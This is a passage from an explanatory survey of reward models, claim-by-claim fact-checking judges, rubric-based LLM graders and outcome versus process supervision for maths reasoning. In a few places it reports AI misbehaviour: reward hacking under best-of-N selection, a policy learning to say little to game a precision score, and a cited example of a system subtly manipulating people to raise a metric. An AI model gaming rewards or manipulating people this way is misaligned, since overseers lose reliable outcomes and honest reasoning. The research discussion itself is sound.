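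ArmoRM scored 89.0 on RewardBench, compared with 83.6 for the single-score model it was built from. RewardBench gives a better and a worse answer to each prompt, and the score is roughly the percentage of pairs a model ranks correctly. The reasoning score rose from 86.4 to 97.3, while the score on ordinary chat fell slightly. ArmoRM was also trained on many more ratings and comparisons, so the gain can't all be credited to splitting the score into parts.

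The gating network's weights depend only on the prompt, so every answer to a given prompt gets the same weights, and the problem with sums in the Frankfurt trip example remains. ArmoRM can still penalize an impossible connection if the connection lowers one of the attribute scores, such as correctness, because each attribute score depends on the whole answer. Each of the four travel checkers was given only a part.

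### Which kind predicts preferences better

Ratings and choices usually come from different datasets, which makes comparisons between them unfair. In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) collected both for the same answers and trained the same 70-billion-parameter model on each.

| Human judgments used for training | RewardBench score |
|---|---|
| Ratings of all five attributes | 92.4 |
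| Ratings of helpfulness only | 93.0 |
| Choices between two answers | 91.5 |
| Choices, counting strong preferences more | 92.7 |
| Helpfulness ratings, then choices with strength | 93.7 |

The first four scores are close, so the format hardly seems to matter, provided the training uses the strength of each preference. The best result in the table came from two kinds of overall judgment, with no separate attributes. The two kinds seem to contain different information, since annotators still consistently preferred one answer in 45.5% of the cases where both had the same helpfulness rating.

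Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Bradley–Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary*, found attribute scores useful. They trained one network to produce both an overall score, learned from choices, and a set of attribute scores, learned from ratings. The table shows their RewardBench results for a two-billion-parameter model.

| Reward model | 400,000 choices, 240,000 AI ratings | 40,000 choices, 20,000 human ratings |
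|---|---|---|
| Overall score, trained alone | 68.2 | 64.2 |
| Attribute scores, trained alone | 50.6 | 55.8 |
| Overall score, trained jointly | 72.8 | 71.0 |
| Attribute scores, trained jointly | 63.6 | 65.4 |

The attribute models had less data, so their poor results alone don't prove that attributes are a worse format. Joint training improved both outputs and made reward hacking harder. In one test, each reward model chose the best of up to 405 candidate answers, and a larger reward model scored the choices. As the number of candidates grew, these scores fell for the ordinary single-score model but kept rising for the jointly trained model. The jointly trained model also did best on unfamiliar kinds of prompts, even when it used only its overall score, so training on attribute ratings had evidently improved what the network learned.

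Averaging the scores of two separately trained models worked less well. On unfamiliar prompts, the combination was worse at picking answers than the single-score model alone, because the attribute model was weak.

NVIDIA, which made the HelpSteer datasets, later collected overall choices on a larger scale. For *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), annotators, including specialists in science and programming, chose between answers in 40,476 samples, giving the strength of each preference and a short reason for it. Reward models trained on this data reached 82.4% on the harder RM-Bench test, about 10 points above the previous best. The paper also explains that RewardBench is no longer informative because the top models exceed 95% and formatting gives away the answer in some pairs, where only the correct solution has its final answer in a box.

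On this evidence, a single score trained on many careful comparisons predicts people's preferences at least as well as separate attribute scores, and better when good attribute ratings are scarce. Adding attribute ratings in training can improve the single score further, especially if a policy will be optimized against it. These tests somewhat favour single scores because they count an overall choice as the right answer. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models*, caution that accuracy on such comparison pairs may not match how useful a reward model is in practice. Scoring finer parts might also work better than scoring broad attributes, as Chen and colleagues argue for checklists written from each instruction.

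Developers can also use attribute ratings to filter training data. A 4 for helpfulness means the same on every prompt, so they can discard examples rated below a fixed mark. They can't do this with Bradley-Terry scores, which ranged from −33.5 to 2.7 in the best model from *HelpSteer2-Preference*.

### Who sets the weights

When a reward model is trained on a single overall score, each annotator weighs the qualities against each other mentally, without a formula, and Dawes's studies suggest that people do this inconsistently. With separate scores, developers have to choose the weights openly. Wu, Hu and colleagues set theirs by hand. *HelpSteer2* used 0.65 for helpfulness, 0.8 for correctness and 0.45 for coherence, because these weights best separated better answers from worse ones on RewardBench. Choosing weights this way effectively lets the benchmark's creators decide what matters, and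 makes a high score on the benchmark less impressive.

ArmoRM's weights come from annotators' choices, so the people the developers hired decide how much each part score counts. *Steerable Pluralism* (2025) rejects the idea of one correct set of weights. It uses the HelpSteer2 attributes to define many preference targets and tests how well a model can adapt to each.

Researchers also disagree about whether weights should depend on the prompt. Wang, Xiong and colleagues argue that fixed weights are too rigid, because safety matters a great deal for some prompts and hardly at all for a maths problem. Some evidence supports them. A seven-billion-parameter model from Zhang and colleagues got 79.9 on RewardBench when its jointly trained attribute scores were simply averaged, and 89.0 when a gating network weighted them by prompt. But a simple average counts verbosity as much as correctness, so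 well-chosen fixed weights might have closed much of that gap.

A gating network makes the reward harder to inspect. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying the insides of reward models, searches for the direction in a model's internal activity that raises the reward. ArmoRM has no single direction of this kind because its gating network changes the weights with every prompt. The gating network can also make mistakes. If it treated a dangerous request as chemistry homework, it could give safety almost no weight, and even accurate safety scores would barely affect the reward.

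### Summaries of summaries

In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, an ambitious early attempt to split the task itself, Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021) at OpenAI set out to train a model to summarize whole novels. A person needed more than 12 hours to read a book and another hour to summarize it, over 50 times as long as one of the smaller tasks the researchers used instead.

The program cut each book into about 200 passages. A version of GPT-3, a 2020 language model, summarized each passage, then summarized groups of 10 to 13 of those summaries, and continued until one summary covered the book. At every level, people compared two summaries of the same input, a reward model learned from their choices, and the summarizing model was trained to score higher on that reward model. People judged each summary only against its direct input, which at the higher levels was a set of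 other summaries, so nobody had to read the book.

For the final test, two people read each of 40 popular books from 2020, wrote their own summaries, and rated the model's summaries from 1 to 7. More than 5% of the best model's summaries got a 6 and more than 15% got a 5, but on average they were far worse than the human-written ones. Ratings for whole books were also significantly lower than ratings for the smaller tasks at any level.

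Some of that drop came from ordinary mistakes that passed from one level to the next. But the readers also found faults that were hard or impossible to see from a single passage. The summaries often read like lists of events, and one summary of Barack Obama's memoir never mentioned the presidency. In *Pride and Prejudice*, a character asks for the heroine's hand for a dance, and the model, which had only the local passage, summarized this as a marriage proposal. Wu, Ouyang and colleagues also worried that summaries would miss themes that build up through small details, such as a growing resentment, because each detail is too minor for any chapter summary to include. The choice of where to cut the book also noticeably changed the final summary.

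More training at the higher levels might have restored some coherence, but a policy trained on all levels did no better than one trained only on the opening passages of books and the first summary that combined them. This may be because the people comparing summaries agreed less when the input summaries were incoherent. Letting them check the original text might have helped, but GPT-3 could process only 2,048 tokens, or roughly 1,500 words, at a time.

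## Language-model judges that check claims one by one

An answer's factual accuracy seems easier to judge in parts than the quality of a book summary, because anyone can look up a date without reading the sentences around it. In 2023 and 2024, researchers used this idea to build automatic fact-checkers that split a long answer into *atomic claims* (short statements that each contain one piece of information), checked each claim separately, and reported the share that passed.

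### Splitting, looking up and counting

*FActScore* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023) checks individual claims because a single sentence can be partly right. ChatGPT's sentences contained 4.4 claims on average, and 40% of the sentences mixed supported and unsupported claims. An answer's FActScore is the share of its claims that a trusted source supports, and a model's score is the average over the prompts it answers.

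This formula assumes that nobody could dispute whether the source supports a claim, that every claim matters equally, and that the source doesn't contradict itself. Min and colleagues used biographies, with Wikipedia as the source, because this combination roughly meets those assumptions.

People first checked the claims by hand, in biographies of 183 people. InstructGPT scored 42.5%, ChatGPT 58.3%, and PerplexityAI, which could search the web, 71.5%. ChatGPT's score fell from 80% to 16% as the people became more obscure. In seven of 30 PerplexityAI errors, the checker had to read a whole Wikipedia page to check one claim, because the only sign of the error was that the page left out something it would have mentioned if true, such as an actress's role in a film.

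Having people check a biography cost about $4, so Min and colleagues also had language models split each biography into claims and check them against passages retrieved from Wikipedia. This automatic version estimated the human scores with an error of less than 2%.

In 2024, Jerry Wei and colleagues introduced SAFE, which searches for evidence on each claim. SAFE also rewrites claims to make sense on their own, as Marinescu, Bhattacharjya and colleagues describe in *FactReasoner* (2025). This step replaces pronouns and incomplete names with full names from the original text.

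A biography by Llama 2, a 2023 model, can show how these steps work. In *Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies*, Chiang and Lee (2024) had the model write about Dick Hanley from retrieved Wikipedia passages. The biography, shortened here, describes a swimmer who was born in 1936 and died in 1970.

1. The program splits the text into "He was a swimmer", "He was born in 1936" and "He died in 1970".
2. It replaces "He" with "Dick Hanley" in each claim.
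3. It looks up each claim and finds support for all three in Wikipedia.
4. It divides three by three and reports a score of 100%.

But Wikipedia has pages on two men called Dick Hanley. The swimmer was born in 1936, and the man who died in 1970 was known for American football, so the biography describes somebody who never existed. Adding the full name in the second step doesn't help, because both men share it.

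### True claims that mislead together

The Hanley biography has the same kind of fault as the trip through Frankfurt. To find out how often models make such mistakes, Chiang and Lee collected 500 names, each shared by an average of 4.6 people on Wikipedia, and had several models write biographies.

They also revised the score. D-FActScore groups the claims that a reader would take to be about one person, finds the Wikipedia page that best matches the group, and checks the whole group against that page alone. If it picks the swimmer's page for Hanley, the claim about 1970 fails and the shortened biography scores 67%. Another biography, of John Hemming, combined a historian's childhood with a second man's school and a third man's physics degree. It scored 100% on FActScore and 71% on D-FActScore.

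Human annotators calculated both scores for 100 biographies from each of three models.

| Model | FActScore | D-FActScore |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 98.3 | 92.1 |
| Llama 2 13B | 94.8 | 78.4 |
| Tulu 2 13B | 91.9 | 83.2 |

Llama scores higher than Tulu on the first measure and lower on the second. Chiang and Lee found that Llama was good at copying sentences from the retrieved passages, while Tulu was better at telling people apart. When language models replaced humans for the grouping and checking, Llama's score dropped only from 95.3 to 86.4, so the automatic version detected only about half of the problem.

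True statements can also mislead because of their order. Zheng, Lapata and Pan (2025), in *Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts*, give the example of a story in which Mike is violent towards Amy, they break up, and Amy later goes out with John. If a retelling puts the outing first, Amy seems to have provoked the violence.

Their benchmark, MontageLie, contains 1,303 cases based on summaries of books and television episodes. GPT-4o mini, a small 2024 model, split each summary into events and wrote a fluent new version with the events in shuffled order. A judge then scored the correct and shuffled versions against the original source. The table shows how often a judge would score a correct version above a shuffled one, where guessing gives 50%.

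| Judge | Average over four levels of shuffling |
|---|---|
| FActScore, using GPT-4o mini | 50.5% |
| Best sentence-by-sentence checker | 56.6% |
| GPT-4o mini reading the whole text | 64.2% |
| DoveScore, using GPT-4o mini | 65.3% |

FActScore did no better than guessing, while the same model scored 14 points higher when it read the whole text. Current models would probably do even better at this, but a stronger model wouldn't help FActScore much because the claims it checks are all true.

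Zheng and colleagues designed DoveScore to account for the order of events. It separates claims about events from descriptions, and multiplies the share of event claims that are correct by an order score, which is 1 minus the share of event pairs in the wrong order. It then averages the result with the share of descriptions that are correct, weighting each by its number of claims. Suppose a text has eight event claims and two descriptions, all true, but 60% of the event pairs are reversed. DoveScore would give the text 0.8 × 1 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.52, while FActScore would give it 1. However, DoveScore was only one point better than having the model read the whole text, and slightly worse when few events had moved.

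Each repair tests only one relation between claims, either whether they are about the same person or whether the events are in the right order. Other relations go unchecked. Chiang and Lee give the example of a sentence claiming that Tokyo has about 14 million people because Mount Fuji is Japan's highest mountain. Both facts are true, but neither repair tests whether one caused the other.

FactReasoner models many more relations, but mostly between claims and evidence. It starts by giving each claim a 50% chance of being true and each passage from a reliable source a 99% chance. A language model then estimates how strongly each passage supports or contradicts each claim, and the program combines these estimates. In one example, a passage supports a claim with a probability of 0.8 and another contradicts it with a probability of 0.9, leaving the claim with a 32% chance of being true. Adding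 a third passage that contradicts the second raises this to 59%.

FactReasoner's average error in estimating the share of supported claims was 0.11, compared with 0.16 for FActScore, in a test on 157 biographies using Llama 3.1 70B. The gain came from checking each claim against the passages retrieved for all the other claims as well as its own. Adding relations between passages made no difference. For an answer with 30 claims and 60 different passages, FactReasoner needs 1,800 comparisons, while FActScore needs 30. FactReasoner has no direct links between claims, so it can give a full score to a misleading combination of well-supported claims.

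### Splitting the answer or the reference

FActScore also doesn't penalize an answer for leaving things out, and Min and colleagues point out that a model can score higher by writing fewer facts or declining to answer. *FACTCORRECTOR* (Carnerero-Cano, Pronesti and colleagues, 2026) introduces a tool that rewrites answers using FactReasoner's results. In the paper's example, the share of supported claims rises from 0.42 to 0.93, partly because the tool removes a claim it couldn't verify. Removing such a claim is often sensible, but a policy trained only on this score could learn to say very little.

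Wei and colleagues dealt with this by adding recall (R), which is the number of supported claims divided by a target, K, and capped at 1. They combined it with precision (P), the share of claims that are supported, using the formula 2PR / (P + R). Suppose K is 20. An answer with five claims, all supported, has a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.25, so it scores 0.40. An answer with 24 supported claims out of 30 has a precision of 0.8 and a recall of 1, so it scores 0.89.

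This rewards longer answers, but it only counts claims. An answer about a medicine could reach the target with 20 true statements about the medicine's history and never mention the side effects. To notice that omission, a judge needs a list of what the answer should contain.

Zhang (2026), in *Atomic and Holistic LLM Judges for Reference-Grounded Support Labels*, tested whether it matters which text the judge splits. Each judge saw a question, a reference answer and a candidate answer, and had to call the candidate supported, partially supported or unsupported. A correct but incomplete answer counted as partially supported. Zhang compared four prompts, each using a single call to the model, with the same inputs and a similar level of detail in the instructions:

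- *Split the answer:* list the candidate's claims and look for each one in the reference.
- *Holistic rubric:* judge the whole candidate on correctness, completeness and unsupported detail, without listing its claims.
- *Split the reference:* list the reference's claims and look for each one in the candidate.
- *Split both:* make both lists and do both checks.

The questions came from three datasets. TruthfulQA's questions are about common misconceptions, ASQA's are ambiguous and need several answers, and QAMPARI's have long lists of answers. Zhang took 200 questions from each dataset and made two candidates per question, giving 400 rows per dataset. One candidate was an exact copy of the reference. The other was a wrong answer for TruthfulQA, and half of the expected answers for ASQA and QAMPARI. The table shows the percentage of rows that each judge labelled correctly.

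| Dataset | Judge | Split the answer | Holistic rubric | Split the reference | Split both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | Opus 4.6 | 97.5 | 97 | 98.5 | 98 |
| | GPT-4.1 | 97.75 | 96.75 | 97.25 | 98 |
| | Gemini Flash Lite | 96.25 | 93 | 95.5 | 96.75 |
| | Sonnet 4.6 | 97.5 | 94.5 | not tested | not tested |
| ASQA | Opus 4.6 | 77.75 | 85 | 97.5 | 90 |
| | GPT-4.1 | 56.5 | 72 | 93.25 | 80.25 |
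| | Gemini Flash Lite | 55 | 69.75 | 86.75 | 75.5 |
| | Sonnet 4.6 | 71.5 | 81 | not tested | not tested |
| QAMPARI | Opus 4.6 | 97.5 | 99.25 | 99.5 | 98.25 |
| | GPT-4.1 | 92.75 | 99.75 | 99.5 | 98.75 |
| | Gemini Flash Lite | 95.25 | 99.25 | 99.75 | 99.25 |
| | Sonnet 4.6 | 96.25 | 99.5 | not tested | not tested |

On ASQA, compared with using the holistic rubric, splitting the answer made judges 7.25 to 15.5 points less accurate, and splitting the reference made them 12.5 to 21.25 points more accurate. A judge that called every candidate supported would get 50%, so the low scores are worse than they look. GPT-4.1 recognized only 16% of the half-answers as partial when it split the answer, but 87% when it split the reference.

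One of the ASQA questions shows why. The reference covers when Congress passed the 13th Amendment and when the states ratified it, but the candidate gives only the ratification date, December 6, 1865. A judge that splits the candidate into claims gets one claim, finds it in the reference, and has nothing left to check. A judge that splits the reference also looks for the passage of the amendment and finds that the candidate leaves it out.

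On TruthfulQA, the errors are in claims the candidate answer makes, so splitting the answer into claims gives the judge each faulty claim to check. Judging claim by claim was 0.5 to 3.25 points more accurate than using the holistic rubric, though only the differences for Gemini and Sonnet were statistically significant. Zhang suggests that checking claims one by one helps a judge find contradictions but gives it no way to find omissions.

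Splitting both texts should in theory catch both kinds of fault, but on ASQA it was less accurate than splitting only the reference. It also used 71% to 74% more tokens than the holistic rubric, while splitting only the reference used 28% to 29% more.

The comparison may be flawed, because the holistic prompt mentioned completeness and the main prompt for splitting the answer didn't. Zhang therefore tried another splitting prompt that asked for both accuracy and completeness. On 50 ASQA rows, Opus 4.6 got 78% right with that prompt, compared with 88% to 94% with three holistic prompts.

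The labels are a more serious limitation. Zhang made the half-answers by mechanically keeping the first half of the expected answers, so a judge that splits the reference performs almost exactly the test that defines those labels. When Zhang labelled 60 rows by hand, nine labels changed. All nine were for ASQA half-answers, including the one about the 13th Amendment, that Zhang considered correct though not exhaustive.

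The order reversed with the hand-made labels. Splitting the answer got 54 or 55 of the 60 rows right, the holistic rubric 52 or 53, and splitting the reference 50 to 52. These differences are small, and Zhang was the only labeller and may have seen the judges' verdicts. But they show that the best method depends on how complete an answer has to be. A doctor who asks which drugs interact with a medicine needs the whole list, while someone who asks when the states ratified an amendment probably needs one date.

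Judges that split the reference can also be too strict with normal answers. Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 wrote 100 full answers to ASQA questions, and these judges accepted only 16% to 38% of them. Some of the answers were incomplete, so nobody knows how many of the rejections were mistakes.

### Checklists from expert answers

Splitting both the reference answer and the answer being judged worked much better on legal questions. Yu, Seedat and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Pointwise Scores*, used 224 questions about US law. Legal editors wrote the reference answers, separating required information from what is only helpful. In their method, DeCE, a language model turns the required information into a checklist and tests the judged answer against it, which gives a recall score. The model also splits the judged answer into elements and looks for each one in the full reference, which gives a precision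 score.

In one example, the reference supports four of an answer's six elements, so precision is 0.67. The answer meets three of the four criteria on the checklist, so recall is 0.75. DeCE combines them as 5PR / (4P + R), which counts recall more heavily and gives 0.73 here.

Legal experts scored 100 answers for precision and recall, and DeCE's combined scores had a correlation of 0.78 with theirs. When the same model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, gave each answer a single grade from 0 to 4, the correlation was 0.35. RAGChecker, an older method that also splits both texts but treats all claims as equally important, reached 0.38. Good checklists therefore seem to matter more than splitting alone. The experts reviewed DeCE's 979 criteria, changed 12% of them, rejected seven and added 20 that the model had missed.

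However, the experts had also given some answers a single overall grade, and the result reverses when those grades are the standard. The holistic judge's correlation with them was 0.59, and DeCE's was 0.46. Each method was better at predicting the grades of experts who had used the same format. The two tests used different sets of answers, with one expert per answer, so the figures aren't strictly comparable. But a developer who read only one of the results would reach the opposite conclusion about splitting from a developer who read only the other.

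DeCE's separate scores are still useful for identifying what is wrong with an answer. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest average grade from the holistic judge, 3.56 out of 4. Its median DeCE recall was about 1, but its median precision was only about 0.42. Some of that low precision may be unfair, because a legal question can have several valid precedents, and DeCE counts a correct one as unsupported if the reference doesn't include it.

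### One prompt or one for each criterion

The RAND report *Simpler Is Better for Autograders* (Dev, Paskov and colleagues, 2026) compared five ways to have a language model grade open-ended work. In the simplest, the model received the whole rubric in one prompt and gave one score. Two others split the judgment. In one, the model answered a yes-or-no question about each required item, and in the other it scored a tree of weighted subcriteria. Of the last two, one used a model to rewrite the rubric and the other used software to optimize the prompt. Neither gave a consistent improvement.

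The table shows the average distance from experts' grades as a percentage of the grading scale, so lower is better. Each range covers five models from 2024 and 2025.

| Task | How the judgment was split | One rubric | Split |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student essays | Subcriteria | 11.9–13.6 | 13.6–18.0 |
| Replies to harmful requests | Subcriteria | 9.8–14.6 | 19.6–38.7 |
| Biology answers | Required items | 12.0–26.3 | 13.6–15.5 |
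| AI agents ordering DNA | Required items | 3.8–10.5 | 7.6–13.1 |

All five models did better with one rubric on every task except biology, although GPT-4.1 was almost equally accurate with either method on the essays. On biology, the three weaker models did better with separate items, while GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o did better with one rubric. Most of those differences could be due to chance. Dev and colleagues suggest that small models have trouble keeping track of many criteria in one prompt.

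The biology questions also came with lists of up to 22 items that the experts had used for grading, while the essays had one overall grade from 1 to 6. As with the legal answers, splitting the judgment into parts worked best where the human graders had done the same. The poor results for subcriteria may also come from their weights, which Dev and colleagues tuned on artificial examples.

Their main result, that a single rubric cut errors by 9 to 25 percentage points, comes from comparing stronger models with weaker ones that also used a single rubric. Most of the reduction therefore probably reflects the choice of model, and the result does not compare a single rubric with splitting.

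The RAND study changed the criteria as well as the prompts when it split the essay rubric. Rao and Callison-Burch kept the criteria the same and varied only whether a judge saw one criterion per request or the whole rubric at once. Three fast 2026 models, GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, gave a separate verdict on every criterion in both setups. The numbers changed somewhat, but the main findings were the same.

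One of those findings is that different judges make the same mistakes. Rao and Callison-Burch also tested Jev, a classifier that gives probabilities for a fixed set of answers and writes no text. On the criteria where Jev was most confident and disagreed with the human label, the language models repeated its answer 96% of the time when judging one criterion at a time. If their errors had been independent, the figure would have been about 50%. Some of the human labels may be wrong, which would make the judges look more alike in their mistakes than they are. A majority vote among three such models on each criterion would still correct far fewer errors than a vote among independent judges.

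## Training on final answers or on each reasoning step

Developers who train a model to solve maths problems can give feedback only on its final answer, which is called *outcome supervision*, or on each step of its reasoning, which is called *process supervision*. Final answers are easy to grade because a program can compare them with an answer key. To grade the steps, a person or another model usually has to read them.

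The two methods can disagree about the same solution. Suppose Maya buys four pens at £3 each and a notebook for £5, and pays with a £20 note. A model works out her change like this:

1. The pens cost 4 × 3 = £14.
2. With the notebook, that makes 14 + 5 = £17.
3. The change is 20 − 17 = £3.

The final answer of £3 is correct, but two of the three steps are wrong. The model priced the pens at £14 instead of £12, then added 14 and 5 to get 17 instead of 19. The two errors cancel out, so a grader who checks only the final answer would pass the solution. This is the opposite of the trip through Frankfurt, where every part passed but the whole failed.

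An *outcome reward model* learns to predict whether a solution reaches the right answer, so its training data would label Maya's solution correct. A *process reward model* learns from labels on steps and estimates the chance that each step is correct. It might give these three steps 0.05, 0.10 and 0.95. To rank whole solutions, a program must combine the step scores into one, usually by taking their product (0.005 here) or their minimum (0.05). Both rules rank this solution below one with three sound steps.

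Process reward models normally take the problem and all the earlier steps as input when scoring a step. This gives them more context than the four travel checkers had, so they can detect when step 2 misuses a number from step 1.

### Similar answers, different reasoning

Uesato, Kushman and colleagues at DeepMind ran the first thorough comparison of the two approaches in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (2022). They used grade-school word problems and a 70-billion-parameter model. One version learned from its own solutions that reached the right answer. Another learned to imitate solutions written by people, which counts as process supervision because the model sees every step. For each test problem, each version wrote 96 solutions, and either a majority vote or a reward model picked one.

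People then read solutions that had reached the right answer and looked for mistakes in the steps.

| Training | How the solution was picked | Wrong final answers | Right answers with a faulty step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers only | Majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Human solutions | Majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Right answers only | Outcome reward model | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Human solutions | Outcome reward model | 14.8% | 4.4% |
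| Human solutions | Process reward model | 14.1% | 3.5% |

The training method had little effect on the final answers but a much larger effect on the reasoning behind them. The last column is too noisy to separate the last two rows, since it comes from 200 solutions per version and the raters often disagreed. The 3.5% would be 0.5% if a fault counted only when both raters saw it, and 6.5% if one rater was enough.

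The outcome reward model did surprisingly well at avoiding faulty steps. Uesato and colleagues found that its scores agreed more closely with people's judgments of the steps than with the final-answer labels it was trained on. They warn that this may be peculiar to their dataset. In simple arithmetic, detecting a mistake may be the easiest way to predict a wrong answer. The two reward models were also closely related, because the process model started as a copy of the outcome model and was then trained on only 1,560 labelled solutions.

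### 800,000 step labels

A year later at OpenAI, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues repeated the comparison with harder problems, a version of GPT-4 and far more labels (*Let's Verify Step by Step*, 2023). People marked each step positive, negative or neutral (valid but unhelpful or subtly misleading), and stopped at the first negative step. The training set had about 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions.

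Most of these solutions were wrong but convincing. After each round of labelling, the researchers retrained the process reward model and gave labellers the wrong-answer solutions it scored highest. The model must have scored at least one step wrongly in each, so the labellers spent their time correcting its mistakes. In a smaller experiment, one label on solutions chosen this way was about as useful as 2.6 labels on randomly chosen solutions.

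The test was *best-of-N*, in which a language model writes N solutions to a problem, the reward model picks the one it scores highest, and a program checks that solution's final answer. With 1,860 solutions per problem, the process reward model picked a correct answer for 78.2% of 500 problems. The outcome reward model did only slightly better than a majority vote, and the process model's lead over it grew as N increased.

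On 234 questions from recent exams, with 100 solutions each, the process model scored 72.9%, the outcome model 63.8% and a majority vote 61.3%. The outcome model scored lower than the vote in calculus, chemistry and physics, and its overall lead over the vote came from competition maths.

The step-by-step judge did better here even though best-of-N counts only final answers, which should favor a judge trained on final answers. With the legal answers, by contrast, each judge agreed best with experts who graded in its own format.

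The rule for combining step scores hardly mattered. Replacing the product with the minimum lowered the result from 78.2% to 77.6%, or three problems out of 500, even though the product slightly penalizes solutions with more steps. This is probably because the winner in best-of-N is chosen from hundreds of solutions and is likely to have high scores on every step, so most rules would choose it or a similar one.

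The process model still missed some errors. In one problem, Alice and Bob each have a bag containing one ball of each of five colours. Alice moves a random ball to Bob's bag, Bob then moves a random ball back, and the task is to find the probability that the bags end up with the same contents. The solution counts five ways to swap balls of the same colour, one per colour, and the model accepted this step. The step looks reasonable unless the checker remembers that Alice's move gave Bob a second ball of that colour. Bob can return either one, so there are ten ways, and the answer is 1/3 rather than 1/6.

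### Which outcome labels are fair

The large experiment doesn't isolate the effect of step labels, because the two reward models learned from different solutions. The outcome model had about ten times as many, chosen at random. Lightman and colleagues therefore ran a controlled comparison with much smaller models. They gave three sets of models identical solutions and changed only the labels. Since people couldn't label so many solutions, the large process reward model took their place:

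- *Step labels:* the large model marked each step up to the first mistake.
- *Strict outcome labels:* the large model marked a whole solution correct only if it accepted every step.
- *Answer-key labels:* a program marked a solution correct if its final answer was right.

Step labels produced the best reward models at every dataset size. Strict outcome labels came second, clearly ahead of answer-key labels.

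Maya's solution counts as correct under answer-key labels but incorrect under strict outcome labels. The gap between step labels and strict outcome labels therefore measures the value of knowing *where* a solution goes wrong. The gap between step labels and answer-key labels also includes the harm from rewarding lucky solutions like this one.

Lightman and colleagues consider the strict labels the more relevant baseline because, they argue, lucky solutions are unusually common when problems have short numerical answers. They invite readers to disagree, and there's a decent case for doing so. A judge can produce a strict label only by checking every step, so in the terms used for the travel plans it is a decomposed judgment with an "all must pass" rule. A developer who chooses outcome supervision because it is cheap will get labels based on an answer key instead. Step labels beat both baselines,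 so the dispute is only about the size of the advantage.

Lightman and colleagues attribute the conflict with the earlier DeepMind result to scale. In their data, a small amount of process supervision worked about as well as a large amount of outcome supervision, and the advantage of process supervision appeared as the number of step labels grew.

### The safety argument

Both teams also cared about steps for a reason largely unrelated to accuracy. A model rewarded only for results may get them in ways that its developers would reject if they understood them. Uesato and colleagues give the example of a system that subtly manipulates people to improve a metric. Process supervision rewards reasoning that people have read and approved, so it gives the model less incentive to use such methods and produces reasoning that people can follow.

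Safety methods often make a model less capable, a loss that researchers call an *alignment tax*. Lightman and colleagues argue that process supervision has a negative alignment tax because it improved performance, and that developers might therefore adopt it out of self-interest.

Their experiment supports only part of this. It used the reward model to choose between finished solutions but never trained the solution-writing model against it, so that model couldn't learn which flawed solutions the reward model would accept. Uesato and colleagues did train against both kinds of reward model and got nearly the same rate of wrong answers, 12.9% with the process model and 12.7% with the outcome model. Approval of the written steps also protects people only if those steps reflect how the model reached its answer.

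### How much harder is learning from totals?

In *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025) prove that, under certain conditions, training on step labels instead of single verdicts only limitedly reduces the number of labels a model needs, even though step labels contain more information.

Their argument resembles working out prices from old receipts. A shopper who kept only the totals can still estimate what each item costs, provided the baskets were varied enough. In the same way, a learner can look for step rewards whose sums best match the recorded totals, fill in these estimates, and pass the result to any algorithm that needs step rewards. The error in the estimated value of a new policy is at most about

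H^(3/2) × √(C × ln(M/δ) / N)

where H is the number of steps, N is the number of recorded attempts, M is the number of reward functions under consideration and δ is the accepted chance of failure. For a fixed error, N has to grow with the cube of H. That is expensive but *polynomial*, which in this field means manageable compared with exponential growth.

C measures *coverage*, or how well the old attempts represent what the new policy will do. For example, a drive might pass through 20 towns with two roads out of each, where past drivers chose at random and the new policy always takes the better road. The new policy takes each better road twice as often as the past drivers did, so C is 2. If the theorem had required coverage of complete routes, C would have been 2²⁰, or about a million. Jia and colleagues show that coverage of individual steps is enough even when the learner receives only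 totals.

Two of the conditions are hard to meet when a language model reasons in text. A model's situation at step 20 includes everything it has written. If every different text counts as a different situation, only one route leads to each situation, whereas drivers can reach the same town by different roads. C can then be as large as it is for complete routes. The theorem also assumes that the total is the sum of the true step rewards. Grading with an answer key breaks this assumption for Maya's solution, which gets full marks despite two faulty steps.

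Guo (2026), in the doctoral thesis *The Deterministic Horizon*, argues that training on final answers requires more examples than training on step labels. Guo's theorem puts the ratio at about n / ln n, where n is the number of steps. For 20 steps, that is about 6.7 times as many examples. The result depends on a condition called *chain non-redundancy*, which holds when two models can give the same final answers equally often but differ in their intermediate steps, so final answers alone can't distinguish them. If the condition fails, the ratio shrinks to a constant.

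Guo points out that these results are compatible. Jia and colleagues rule out an exponential gap under good coverage but allow polynomial factors, and n / ln n is within those because it grows more slowly than n. They also study a different task, choosing a policy from recorded attempts, while Guo studies learning to check a solution.

Guo's exact ratio needs caution, though. Both error bounds in the theorem grow in proportion to n and differ only in their logarithms, so on their own they imply at most a logarithmic gap. Guo reports a measured ratio of 4.8 on competition problems, close to the 5.4 predicted for their average length. This gives the formula some support but doesn't fix the derivation.

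*Sample Complexity of Autoregressive Reasoning* (2026) proves that when a learner sees every step in a chain of reasoning, the number of examples it needs has an upper limit that doesn't depend on the chain's length. This holds for model classes whose complexity is finite in a standard technical sense.

*The Critical Horizon* (Emadi, 2026) finds an exponential gap where coverage is poor. In this analysis, each later step weakens the evidence about an earlier one by a factor η, so the signal from a step k steps before the end shrinks as ηᵏ. With N samples and initial signal strength s, a learner can trace results back only about ln(Ns) / ln(1/η) steps. For a factory with 10,000 test wafers, s = 0.2 and η = 0.85, that is 47 steps, so a 50-stage production line would need at least one inspection along the way. With η = 0.90, the limit rises to 72 steps and a final test is enough.

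This suggests grading at some intermediate steps, rather than at every step or only at the end. If every step weakens the evidence equally, evenly spaced checkpoints give the best evidence about the step that is hardest to evaluate. Generating many more attempts from the same point has limited benefit because the attempts resemble each other. If their results have a correlation of 0.2, even an unlimited number is worth only about five independent attempts.

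### When a wrong step isn't fatal

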